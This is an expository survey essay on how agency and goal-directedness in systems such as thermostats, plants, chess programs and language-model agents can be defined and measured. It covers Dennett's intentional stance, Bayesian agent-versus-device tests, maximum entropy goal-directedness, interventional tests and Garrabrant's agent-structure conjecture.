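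List argues that the parrot objection is not decisive, citing Levinstein and Herrmann's reply that a system trained only to predict text might still develop beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. Whether a given model has beliefs is then largely an empirical matter. As evidence, he cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models have internal representations of places and dates that are robust to changes in the prompt. A model's answers could therefore vary while some of the information behind them stays the same. But these representations of facts don't show that the model has stable desires.

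List's subject is free will, which he thinks a system has if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through its own intentional states. He doesn't claim that any current AI system qualifies. To decide whether something is an intentional agent, he uses Dennett's test of whether it is predictable from the intentional stance. Dennett thinks passing this test is what makes something an intentional system, but List treats it as evidence that the system really is an agent, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. He compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that its holder can drive but isn't what the ability consists in.

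This version handles Block's machine better because it allows that a lookup table can be predictable from the intentional stance without being an agent. But if usefulness is only evidence, other evidence can outweigh it, and an explanation in terms of beliefs gains less support when a rival explains the same behaviour. List's condition on control suggests a further test. On his account, an intention causes an action if the action would not have happened without the intention and would still have happened with it in similar circumstances. Researchers could test this in a language model by patching the internal state that seems to function as a belief or goal.

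## How can agent-likeness be measured from behaviour?

Dennett's test compares the intentional stance with other ways of predicting a system. To express the result as a number, an observer needs a precise description of the system for each way of predicting it, and a rule for comparing the descriptions. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes using Bayes' rule. It describes a system as a device by giving a rule that turns its inputs into outputs, and as an agent by giving a goal that it pursues. Any system can be described both ways, so the observer compares how well its behaviour supports each description.

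### Agents and devices

The device family of hypotheses contains many possible rules, each of which gives a probability for every output. The agent family contains a list of candidate goals. For each goal, the observer works out the best actions in the system's environment and assumes that the system usually takes one of them, with some unknown rate of error. Each hypothesis has a prior, which is its probability before any evidence comes in. A family's prediction is the average of its members' predictions, weighted by their priors. If the two families start out equally probable, the probability that the system is an agent is

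P(agent | outputs) = *G* / (*G* + *D*),

where *G* and *D* are the probabilities that the agent family and the device family gave to the outputs the system actually produced.

Ideally, a hypothesis that takes ℓ bits to describe has a prior of 2^−ℓ, which favours simple descriptions. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so Newton's laws explain its motion better. For a thermostat, the goal-based and mechanical descriptions are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues think the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo strongly invites the intentional stance even when it plays without search, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights.

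Suppose a robot on a wide, empty floor makes ten moves to the right and reaches a square beside a wall. One hypothesis is that it is a device that always moves right. If that takes two bits to describe, its prior is 1/4. Another is that it is an agent heading for that particular square. This takes four bits, because the description has to identify the square, so its prior is 1/16. Both hypotheses predict all ten moves with certainty, so the odds stay at four to one in favour of the device, and a hundred more runs on the same floor would not change them.

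Now someone puts an obstacle in the way. The robot steps up, passes the obstacle, comes back down and reaches the same square. Under "always move right", it would have pushed against the obstacle, so only the goal hypothesis remains. A more cautious observer might allow a 1% chance of a stray step up under "always move right". The goal hypothesis gives that step a probability of 1/2, since the routes above and below the obstacle are equally short. The step is therefore 50 times as likely under the goal hypothesis, which changes the odds on that hypothesis from 4 to 1 against to 12.5 to 1 in favour.

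The observer could keep the device reading by using a longer rule, such as "move right, or up if something is in the way". This rule is six bits long, so its prior is 1/64. It predicts the step up with certainty, but the goal hypothesis is still twice as probable, and the new rule fails when the robot comes back down. Each new kind of floor may require another clause, which lowers the rule's prior, while the description of the goal stays the same length. So the evidence for a goal comes from varied situations, and repeating one situation adds very little.

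### Circles, walls and balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried their method in a grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. They moved a triangle along various paths and calculated how well the agent and device families predicted its moves. The agent family had four goals, one for each balloon. The device rules could depend only on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. With four moves and six kinds of cell, there are 24 such situations and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules.

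Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a family assigned to a path. Lower is better, and a difference of *x* corresponds to odds of e^*x* to one.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
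| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The direct path to the magenta balloon favours the agent family by about 940 to one. The slow path to the blue balloon also favours it, because that balloon is hard to reach and the simple rules explain the path even less well.

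Two of the results depend heavily on which hypotheses the observer includes. For the path that changes direction, Orseau and colleagues let the agent hypotheses switch goals partway. Without this, the agent family's score is 92.1 and the device family scores better. On the random path, the method gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. But giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6, better than both families. Since the method has no option for "neither", the 92% means only that the device family did less badly than the agent family.

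Priors based on length alone also limit how far any behaviour can favour the agent family. A program that plans how to reach a goal is itself a rule from inputs to outputs, so a device family that contains every program contains a copy of every agent, longer only by the length of the planning code. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising device rules that take a long time to compute, but this could make everything look like an agent, because the agent hypotheses are not penalised for the time their planning takes. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty on the length of a goal's description. In the grid world, they avoided the problem by allowing only simple reactions as device rules.

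### Better than chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) without using the device family. MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

This requires a prediction of how an agent with that utility function would behave, including one that isn't very good at pursuing it. For each level of expected utility that a policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and the level of success. In the usual formal models of sequential decisions, a single number β then sets how competent the predicted agent is. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best options more and more reliably.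 For a single decision, the probability of an option is proportional to e^(β × its expected utility). The measure uses whichever β predicts best:

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ ( log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*k*) ) ].

Here π is the system's policy, *U* the utility function, *s* what the system observes, *d* its decision, *k* the number of options and π_β the predicted policy. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows its policy.

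In their example, a mouse finds cheese on its left or right with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction assigns 80% probability to "towards the cheese", for an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

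The score depends heavily on which utility function the observer tries. A mouse that always moves right gets the cheese half the time, which is no better than chance. It therefore scores 0 if the utility function rewards getting the cheese, but the maximum of 0.69 if the function rewards being on the right.

For the grid robots on the empty floor, suppose the utility is 1 for standing on the charger after eight moves and 0 otherwise. The best prediction gives equal probability to each of the 70 successful routes, out of 65,536 possible sequences of moves. Each of the four robots therefore scores log(65,536/70), or about 6.8. This is their 9.9 bits of optimization power on Yudkowsky's measure, expressed in natural logarithms. MEG can also average over many situations and give partial credit to systems that make mistakes. It gives a full score to a system that reliably does the worst thing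 by the utility function too, since that is equally unlikely to be an accident.

If the observer doesn't know the utility function, a program can search a whole class of them for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure with known and unknown utility functions in a small grid with a cliff, where wind sometimes pushes the agent off course. For the best policy with a single goal square, the score for the true goal was 37.8. With three goal squares it was 16.8, because more policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence. Searching over utility functions gave 33.6 for the same policy, because it always went for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal explained this better than the goal it was optimal for.

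The score for the true goal was also sensitive to mistakes: it was only 2.4 for a policy that was mostly optimal but acted at random 10% of the time. This is probably because the predicted agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas random errors are as common beside the cliff as anywhere else.

As with other uses of utility functions, the measure becomes trivial if utility can depend on the system's own actions, because every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer exclude actions from the utility function. They think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would tell us little, because that text is its actions. The score can also be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out variables that are part of the system's actual goal.

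MEG also can't always distinguish means from ends. If a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, its score for the best-fitting goal about tomorrow is always at least as high as its score for any goal about next week. Because MEG averages over the situations that a policy leads to, two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if those moves lead to different situations.

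### Would it act differently in a different world?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that a method like that of Orseau and colleagues could mistake a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe for an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does. They add that the behaviour of a system with one choice between two options is too simple to compress. They instead define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay as it was if someone widened the pipe.

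"Discovering Agents" illustrates the test with a mouse on ice. The mouse chooses left or right, but 25% of the time it slips and ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%, so choosing right gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% chance of getting it. The experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. Now choosing *left* gives it a 70% chance. The mouse passes the test if it switches to left once it has had enough trials to learn about the change. The test is uninformative if the mouse has no way of learning about the change.

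Further experiments separate means from ends. Suppose the experimenter decides whether the mouse gets the cheese, regardless of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm that uses the results of such experiments to work out which variables are decisions and which are the goals behind them. They proved that it gives the right answer under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that no two agents have the same goal. If a person and a robot assistant share a goal, the algorithm treats them as one agent.

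The result of the test depends on what counts as part of the system. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep turning the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone fails. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Likewise, most networks trained by reinforcement learning fail alone, because their policies no longer change after training, but pass when the training process is included. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. The grid planner can go around an obstacle that its sensors detect, but if someone swapped the wires for left and right, it would keep driving the wrong way unless it could relearn what its motors do.

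This approach can also reveal an influence that a diagram of the system does not show. One proposal for making content recommendation safer was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that it would have no reason to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that designers usually build such a model from past data about users. If people had reacted differently to recommended content, both the model and the recommendations would be different. By their test, the system could therefore still influence its users in a goal-directed way.

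MacDermott and colleagues object that the test requires someone to label some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms", but gives no rule for choosing them. One can describe the same mouse with or without these labels, and the algorithm finds an agent only when they are present. The test also gives a yes-or-no answer, where Dennett's approach suggests a matter of degree. But they grant that MEG is limited because it measures only how well a goal predicts behaviour in the usual conditions. An experiment that changes the conditions can reveal whether the system was pursuing that goal or another that usually coincides with it.

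### Consistent beliefs instead of better predictions

Other researchers ask only whether an interpretation fits a system without contradiction. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which are problems where an agent must act to earn rewards without seeing the full state of the world. An interpretation in their sense assigns a belief to each of the system's internal states. It is consistent if two conditions hold:

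- Whenever an input arrives, the system moves to an internal state whose assigned belief is the one that Bayes' rule requires.
- In every internal state, the system takes the action that is best for the problem, given the assigned belief.

One example is a machine whose internal state is a single number between 0 and 1. It outputs action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. The interpretation treats the number as the machine's degree of belief that something hidden is in condition A rather than condition B. At 0, the machine is certain of B and takes action 1. Under the problem's rules, the hidden thing is then equally likely to be in either condition, and a certain signal has a probability of 1/5 in A and 3/5 in B. If that signal arrives, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 1/4, and the machine's number changes from 0 to 0.25, as the interpretation requires. The machine's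 updates also match Bayes' rule for every other state and signal.

This method requires full knowledge of the system's internal states, so it doesn't measure agency from behaviour alone. It also ignores the system's real surroundings. A machine can have consistent beliefs about a world that doesn't exist, and an interpretation can even attribute actions to a machine with no outputs. But because the method requires exact Bayesian updating and optimal action, it excludes systems that reason only approximately.

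McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, work from behaviour alone, but assume that the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. They interpret the system by imagining an environment for it that sometimes gives a hidden success signal. The interpretation is permissible if the system's policy gives it the best possible chance of at least one success in that environment.

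Every system has such an interpretation, because every policy is equally good in an environment where success is impossible. If the system is deterministic, there is also an environment where its policy is the *only* best one, because any other move makes success impossible. This is much like the utility function that gives 1 to whatever the system does, but with an added belief about the environment. A policy that involves chance can never be the only best one, because if it is best, the deterministic policies it mixes are equally good.

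McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge for Orseau and colleagues, because it means that no kind of behaviour is unique to agents. The Bayesian calculation can still favour one description over the other, but only because the observer has limited the candidate goals or given contrived ones a low prior. McGregor and colleagues' framework doesn't rank goals in this way. They acknowledge this as a crucial gap, because Dennett's point was that the stance is much more useful for some systems than for others.

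Their work also shows how closely beliefs and goals depend on each other. Suppose a system's first move succeeds nine times out of ten, but the system can't tell whether it succeeded. After a success, action A would succeed again, and after a failure, only action B would succeed. If the system needs just one success, it should choose B, because its choice matters only if the first move failed. An observer who thought it wanted as many successes as possible would wrongly conclude that it believed the first move had failed.

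### Tests on language-model agents

Researchers who test language models usually give them the goal in words, so they don't have to infer it. But they still have to tell whether a model that fails lacks ability or isn't really pursuing the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its abilities for a goal, and estimates those abilities from subtasks. Suppose a model succeeds at each of two subtasks 90% of the time. If it used both abilities fully and its errors were independent, it should complete a task that needs both 81% of the time. If it succeeds only 50% of the time, it might not be using its abilities fully, or it might be bad at combining the two steps, which neither subtask measures.

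In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's moves through a grid world with those of optimal policies. They varied the size of the grid, the number of obstacles and the structure of the goals. The model's performance depended on the task's difficulty, but held up when they transformed the grid without making it harder. The example of the robot and the obstacle showed why this kind of varied evidence is needed.

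Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the model and found a rough map with approximate information about its own position and the goal's. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, so some moves that look like mistakes on the real grid may make sense on the map. After the model reasoned in writing, its activations held less information about the layout and more about the next move. They conclude that behavioural tests alone can't show how an agent represents and pursues its goals.

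Another approach is to ask the agent what its goal is. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tests agents that manage a stock portfolio with one assigned goal, such as high profits, and a competing one, such as low emissions. At the end of runs in which the goal switches, the researchers classify each agent's stated goal as the assigned goal, the competing one, a hybrid or something else, and compare it with the agent's actions. A mismatch would show that the other methods can't safely take their candidate goals from a model's own account.

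The test of Kenton and colleagues is unusually easy to apply to language models, because a tester can describe a change in the prompt. If a model reads that two of its tools have swapped functions and then uses them correctly, it has adapted without retraining. But to pass, it should also adapt to changes it has to discover for itself, since otherwise it might only be following the description.

### What the observer must supply

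The five formal methods need different things before they can give an answer.

| Method | System boundary | Candidate goals | Prior | Interventions or other access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Given inputs and outputs | A list or class of goals | Over goals, device rules and the two families | One recorded run and a model of the environment |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Chosen decision variables | A utility function, or a class of them | None | Ability to run other policies in the environment |
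| Kenton and colleagues | Chosen variables, some labelled as mechanisms | None, but the goal must be linked to a chosen variable | None | Many changes to the environment that the system can learn about |
| Biehl and Virgo | Given inputs, internal states and outputs | A complete decision problem to check | None | Full knowledge of the internal states and how they change |
| McGregor and colleagues | Given inputs and outputs | Any imaginary environment with a success signal | None | The system's response to every possible input sequence |

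Someone with a single recording of an animal's movements could use only the method of Orseau and colleagues, and would have to defend the choice of priors. For a program in a simulator, the experiments of Kenton and colleagues are practical and don't require a guess about the goal, provided that the variables include something the goal concerns. MEG suits someone who already suspects a particular goal and wants to know how strongly the behaviour supports it.

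None of the methods determines where the system's boundary lies, and drawing it differently can change the result. The thermostat failed the adaptation test on its own but passed when the system included its designers. For a language-model agent, the system could be the network, the network and its prompt, or the network, its prompt, and the tools and stored notes it uses. A network that forgets everything between runs might not adapt to a change in its tools, but the same network with a file of notes from earlier runs might.

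## How do the four questions sort familiar systems?

The table applies the questions to a language model that can use tools and to ten of the examples on Issawiki, which leaves the answers open. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions and evidence in the literature, and several are disputable.

In the utility function column, "yes" means that a fairly simple function of the state of the world predicts what the system will do in new situations, and does so better than an equally short description of its mechanism. The test needs these limits because an unrestricted utility function fits anything, even the twitching robot. In the intentional stance column, "yes" means that the stance helps an observer who knows what the system can sense and what it is for, but who has not studied its design.

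A chess program with alpha-beta pruning explores the tree of possible moves and replies, skipping any branch that cannot change its choice. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that no computer could carry out in full. It weights every program that could have produced the data so far, giving a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. Suppose only two programs fit, one of 10 bits that predicts a 0 next and one of 15 bits that predicts a 1. Their weights are 32 to 1, so the probability of a 0 is 97%. Rice restricts the entry for Solomonoff induction to the "outer layer", perhaps because some of the programs could themselves describe agents.

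| System | Does it search? | Does it have a world model? | Does a utility function fit? | Does the intentional stance help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No. Its designer did the searching. | No. It represents nothing. | No. "It stays put" predicts as much. | No. The observer already knows what it will do. |
| Thermostat | No. It compares one reading with one setting. | No. It registers the temperature but predicts nothing. | Depends on whether a tie counts. The switching rule is equally short. | Depends on the observer. It helps an owner a little and an engineer not at all. |
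| Plant | No. A shoot bends because its shaded side grows faster. | No. Its daily clock anticipates dawn, but not the effects of growing another way. | Depends on the precision required. "More light" predicts the direction of growth but few details. | Yes. "It wants light" predicts how it will grow at a new window. |
| Missile that steers by formula | No. It computes a single course. | Depends on the formula. Some predict the target's path, others use only its bearing. | Yes. "Closer to the target is better" predicts its turns. | Yes. An observer can expect it to follow a target that swerves. |
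| Alpha-beta chess program | Yes. It generates lines of play and scores them. | Yes. It can work out where any legal move leads. | Yes. Ranking wins above draws and draws above losses predicts its play. | Yes. Looking for the best move rules out most legal ones. |
| Handwritten-digit classifier, after training | No. It scores ten fixed labels and constructs no candidates. | No. It represents nothing about how things change. | No. Its label changes nothing in the world that a function could score. | No. "It believes this is a 7" adds nothing to "it labels sevens correctly". |
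| Pong player trained without a model | Depends on what the training produced. | No, as Rice describes it, though such training doesn't guarantee this. | Depends on the situation. Valuing points predicts ordinary games only. | Depends on the situation. It misleads when the opponent's paddle disappears. |
| Natural selection | Yes, if living variants count as candidates. | No. It can't assess a mutation that hasn't happened. | Depends on whether fitness stays fixed as the population changes. | Depends on the prediction. It suggests useful adaptations, but also a foresight that is missing. |
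| Solomonoff induction | Depends on whether a search must choose. It weighs every hypothesis and picks none. | Depends on the data. It predicts the effects of actions only if the data include actions. | No. It outputs probabilities and steers nothing. | Depends on whether beliefs are enough. It has nothing like desires. |
| Human being | Yes, at least when planning. | Yes. People can work out what would follow from acting differently. | Depends on the choice. Circular preferences and changed goals don't fit. | Yes. People predict one another this way every day. |
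| Language model with tools | Depends on the boundary. Its written reasoning may compare options where a single pass does not. | Depends on the task. The best evidence is of partial maps. | Depends on the wording of the questions. | Depends on the task. It often helps when the goal is known. |

### Where the answers part

A missile can have a world model without searching. Suppose it flies at 500 metres per second, and its target, 3,000 metres ahead, is crossing at right angles at 300 metres per second. To hit the target, the missile must aim ahead of it by an angle whose sine is 300/500, about 37 degrees, and will reach it in 7.5 seconds. The program computes only this course. But if it stores the positions and speeds, it can also predict what would happen on another course. Flying straight ahead, for example, would bring the missile to the target's old position in six seconds, when the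 target would be 1,800 metres away. A simpler homing rule, which turns the missile whenever the bearing to the target shifts, needs no such prediction. *Selection vs Control* puts guided missiles mostly in the same category as thermostats, though Demski says he isn't sure how real missiles work.

Natural selection searches without a world model. It tests enormous numbers of variants, but it can't predict which will succeed, so each has to live to be tested. The giraffe's recurrent laryngeal nerve runs from the brain down the neck, around an artery near the heart and back up to the throat. An engineer would have planned a shorter route, but natural selection can only build on small changes that succeed immediately.

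Whether natural selection has a utility function is less clear. According to Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, evolutionary biologists often model it with the replicator equation,

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ ( *f*ᵢ(*x*) − f̄(*x*) ),

where *x*ᵢ is the share of the population that follows strategy *i*, *f*ᵢ is that strategy's fitness and f̄ is the average fitness. A strategy spreads while it does better than average. But its fitness depends on *x*, the whole mix of strategies, so the scoring rule can change as the population does. If each of three types outbreeds the next in a circle, the population may cycle among them forever, like the traveller who kept buying the same round trip. No fixed ranking of the three types accounts for this.

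The intentional stance works on plants, although they seem to have neither search nor a world model. Demski describes plants as very complex thermostats that achieve complicated goals in complicated surroundings, with no apparent target represented internally. The stance works partly because natural selection has fitted plants' responses to their needs, which is the assumption Dennett uses for animals.

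A mapping service on a phone has both structures. It searches an explicit map for the best route and finds ways around closed roads. Yet people tend to think of it as a tool, while the thermostat, which computes far less, is the standard example of a minimal agent. People see them differently because of what each is connected to. A thermostat reads the temperature of a real room and switches a real heater. If a website did the same computation, with a visitor typing in the temperature and the page displaying "heater on" or "heater off", few people would describe the page as trying to keep a room warm. Conversely, people would be more likely to see the mapping service as an agent if it were connected to a car's steering.

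The intentional stance, Dennett's test, also works on the display. Anyone who assumes that the service will recommend the quickest route, given its traffic data, can predict fairly well what the screen will show. For the self-driving version, the stance also predicts an outcome in the world, that the car will reach its destination even if a road closes. The display can't get drivers to their destination if they ignore it. But if a driver tries to follow its directions, it supplies a new route after every wrong turn, and the driver and phone together behave much like the self-driving car.

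### Two trained players

The verdicts on Pong, a video game in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth, come from experiments. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built players whose decisions pass through readable steps and end in a decision tree, a series of simple comparisons. The tree for Pong moved the player's paddle according to its vertical distance from the *opponent's* paddle and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions have a correlation above 99%. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, both the readable players and ordinary neural networks fell to the level of random play.

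An observer who thought the player wanted to return the ball would have expected no change, because the ball was as visible as before. A desire to stay level with the other paddle fits the results better, but the observer could just as well state the rule. Ordinary games of Pong could never show whether the player was following the ball or following the other paddle, which itself follows the ball. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises the general problem of how to distinguish a system directed at one goal from one directed at a more finely specified goal.

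The problem extends beyond Pong. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents with various algorithms and network designs on simplified versions of the Atari games they had trained on. The agents' performance dropped sharply, while humans' did not. Such an agent's success in the original game is therefore weak evidence that it has any particular goal.

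The decision tree doesn't search, since it only compares measurements with thresholds. The ordinary Pong networks may or may not search, and someone would have to examine their internals to find out. Being trained without a model doesn't rule it out, because the Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied learned to plan under the same kind of training.

For the language model, the closest evidence comes from Arghal and colleagues, who used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. The model received the whole grid as text before every move. A probe of its activations correctly identified the contents of about 70% of squares and placed the model and its goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were the best moves on this decoded map, so faulty information could explain many of the errors.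 But on every size of grid, the model's moves fitted the real grid at least slightly better than they fitted the decoded map.

It is also uncertain whether the model uses the map. Overwriting activations changed its choice of move only when the researchers overwrote all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the move. They leave the causal link an open problem. Like Brooks's robots, a model that can reread the whole grid before each move has little need to store a map. Before the model began its written reasoning, a decoder could also read its next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. This is some evidence that the model had planned a route, but not that it had considered and rejected alternatives.

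The intentional stance predicted this model's behaviour with mixed success. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, as an observer who assumed it had the assigned goal would expect. The researchers then tried grids with a key but no door. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which competed with its instructions. A larger model might well ignore the key.

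### Boundaries, time scales and levels

The digit classifier gets four noes because the table describes it as it is after training. If we count its training by gradient descent as part of the system, the answer to the search question becomes yes, at least on the broader reading.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that every verdict on agency depends on choices of this kind. They use a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. To judge each condition, they say, an observer has to make a choice that the system doesn't settle. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings. In a network that learns to act, the boundary could enclose every layer and the random-number generator, or only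 the last few layers, and this choice can even change which policy is best. If we treat the Pong decision tree alone as the player, its world is a list of distances and speeds and doesn't include the screen.

The answers also depend on the time scale. A thermostat changes its output many times a day but may follow the same rule for twenty years. Abel and colleagues point out that any fixed policy is adaptive if a change of output is enough, but not if the rule itself must change. Someone catching a falling cup has no time to compare alternatives, though the same person may spend a month comparing flats. Natural selection is little more than a filter over a single generation, but becomes a powerful search over many generations of new variation.

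The level of description can change the answer even when the boundary and time scale stay the same. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell without a nervous system, can find the shortest path between pieces of food in a maze. It first spreads along every path and then withdraws from the unsuccessful ones. Taken as a whole, it tries out several routes and keeps the best, which is search in the territory. But Hallgren also gives a control theorist's description of the same organism, in which the density ρᵢ of living material in each segment of tube follows

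dρᵢ/d*t* = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ).

Here ρᵢ* is the segment's set value, the sum runs over neighbouring segments, and α and β are the strengths of the two effects. Each segment works like a thermostat and doesn't compare routes. The equation doesn't explain the maze result by itself. If all the set values were equal, a dead end would stay as full as the shortest path, so the difference between routes has to come from the set values, which are inputs to the equation.

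Hallgren describes scientists from four fields who would disagree about whether the slime mould is an agent, and concludes that features of agency belong to the models researchers choose based on what they want to predict. The example supports only a weaker conclusion, because the slime mould sends tubes down every path whichever model a scientist prefers, and the description of its segments doesn't contradict this.

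### A cluster or a single test

Some researchers respond to cases like these by giving up on a sharp definition. They treat agents as a cluster of systems that tend to share properties such as learning and planning to hit narrow targets. They find it more useful to ask which of these properties a system has than to decide whether borderline cases count as agents. *We are confused about agency* compares agency with life. Living things share principles such as evolution and features such as DNA, but they rely on many different mechanisms, and the post suggests that the same is true of agents.

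Hallgren's comparison of six research fields is consistent with this. All six need goals in their models, four need memory, and only cognitive science needs the ability to represent other minds. These are illustrative judgements, not counts of what published models contain.

Critics of the post replied that biologists before Darwin could have said the same about life, since they had many facts and a classification of species but lacked the idea that explained them. The post's author suspects that the study of agency is already more formal and more unified than biology was in 1800, and doesn't expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. Another critic argued that a correct theory of limited agents should become the theory of unlimited agents as the limits disappear. The author answered that this requirement constrains such a theory but doesn't show that one exists.

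Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. Humans meet this definition especially easily, because we can tell them what has changed. Kenton and colleagues present the definition as an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it. They also think it closely matches a more surprising definition of agents as ways for the future to influence the past, through the agent's model of the future.

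A system's answers to the four questions don't determine whether it passes this test. The alpha-beta program gets a yes on all four but fails, because if someone changed how knights move without editing its code, it would keep planning with the old rules. Natural selection has no model and at best a doubtful utility function, yet it passes. If the snow in some region melted permanently, white fur would no longer hide the animals there, and over many generations their coats would probably darken. Kenton and colleagues could answer that the chess program, like the thermostat, passes when considered together with its designers. That answer keeps the criterion, but the verdict again depends on where we draw the system's boundary.

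A more modest proposal comes from Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, who look for a condition that every agent must meet, even if meeting it isn't enough. They divide systems into three classes:

- Class I systems react to each input and have no memory.
- Class II systems have internal states, so past inputs matter, but their rules stay fixed.
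- Class III systems change their own rules as a result of their activity.

Only Class III systems can be agents. This excludes thermostats, since Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, under Class II. It should also exclude the chess program, because its rules for choosing moves never change. A language model is harder to place. Its weights are fixed during use, but examples early in a conversation change how it treats later inputs, which could count as either memory or a change of rules.

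A property can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and perhaps 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and anyone can check both figures. Kagan and colleagues deny that agency depends on a frame, because they think it would then be a property of the observer's perspective and not an objective feature of the system. But their own test also needs a frame, since the rules of a trained classifier never change, while those of the classifier together with its training process do.

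## Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like structure?

A plant behaves as though it wanted light, but it seems to have no world model and to run no search. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He said the question was not well specified, and that the real task might be to find definitions of both terms that make the claim true, useful and faithful to the original idea. He mostly expected this to fail, but thought the attempt might show what the terms should mean. *Agent structure problem*, a page from Alex Altair's research group Dovetail, calls the claim a "pre-formal conjecture".

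### Tables, wasps and causal history

Garrabrant suggested one possible agent-like architecture. It has a world model and a goal, and it searches possible outputs for one that, according to the model, leads to the goal. The grid planner fits this description, and the table copied from it looks like a counterexample to the claim that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure.

Garrabrant doesn't count such a table as a counterexample, at least not directly, because producing it may require something agent-like, just as the copied table required the planner.

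One could try to get around this with a program that prints every possible table. If a table has ten entries, with four possible moves for each, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, such tables. A few lines of code could print them all without any planning, but specifying which one matches the planner takes 20 bits, as many as writing out the ten moves. Garrabrant answers that pointing to the right table may again require an agent-like architecture.

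His longer conjecture is therefore that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention. He compares this to the claim that correlation does imply causation. When two correlated things don't cause each other, they may share a cause, or someone may have selected the cases where they coincide. For example, if a thousand robots each make eight random moves on the empty five-by-five floor, about one of them will end at the charger. If someone shows us only that robot, it got there by luck, and the person who picked it out did the searching.

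A reader raised the case of the *Sphex* wasp, which responds the same way whenever it meets the same stimulus. In the usual account, the wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of its burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to pull the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the edge and inspects again. It may repeat this dozens of times.

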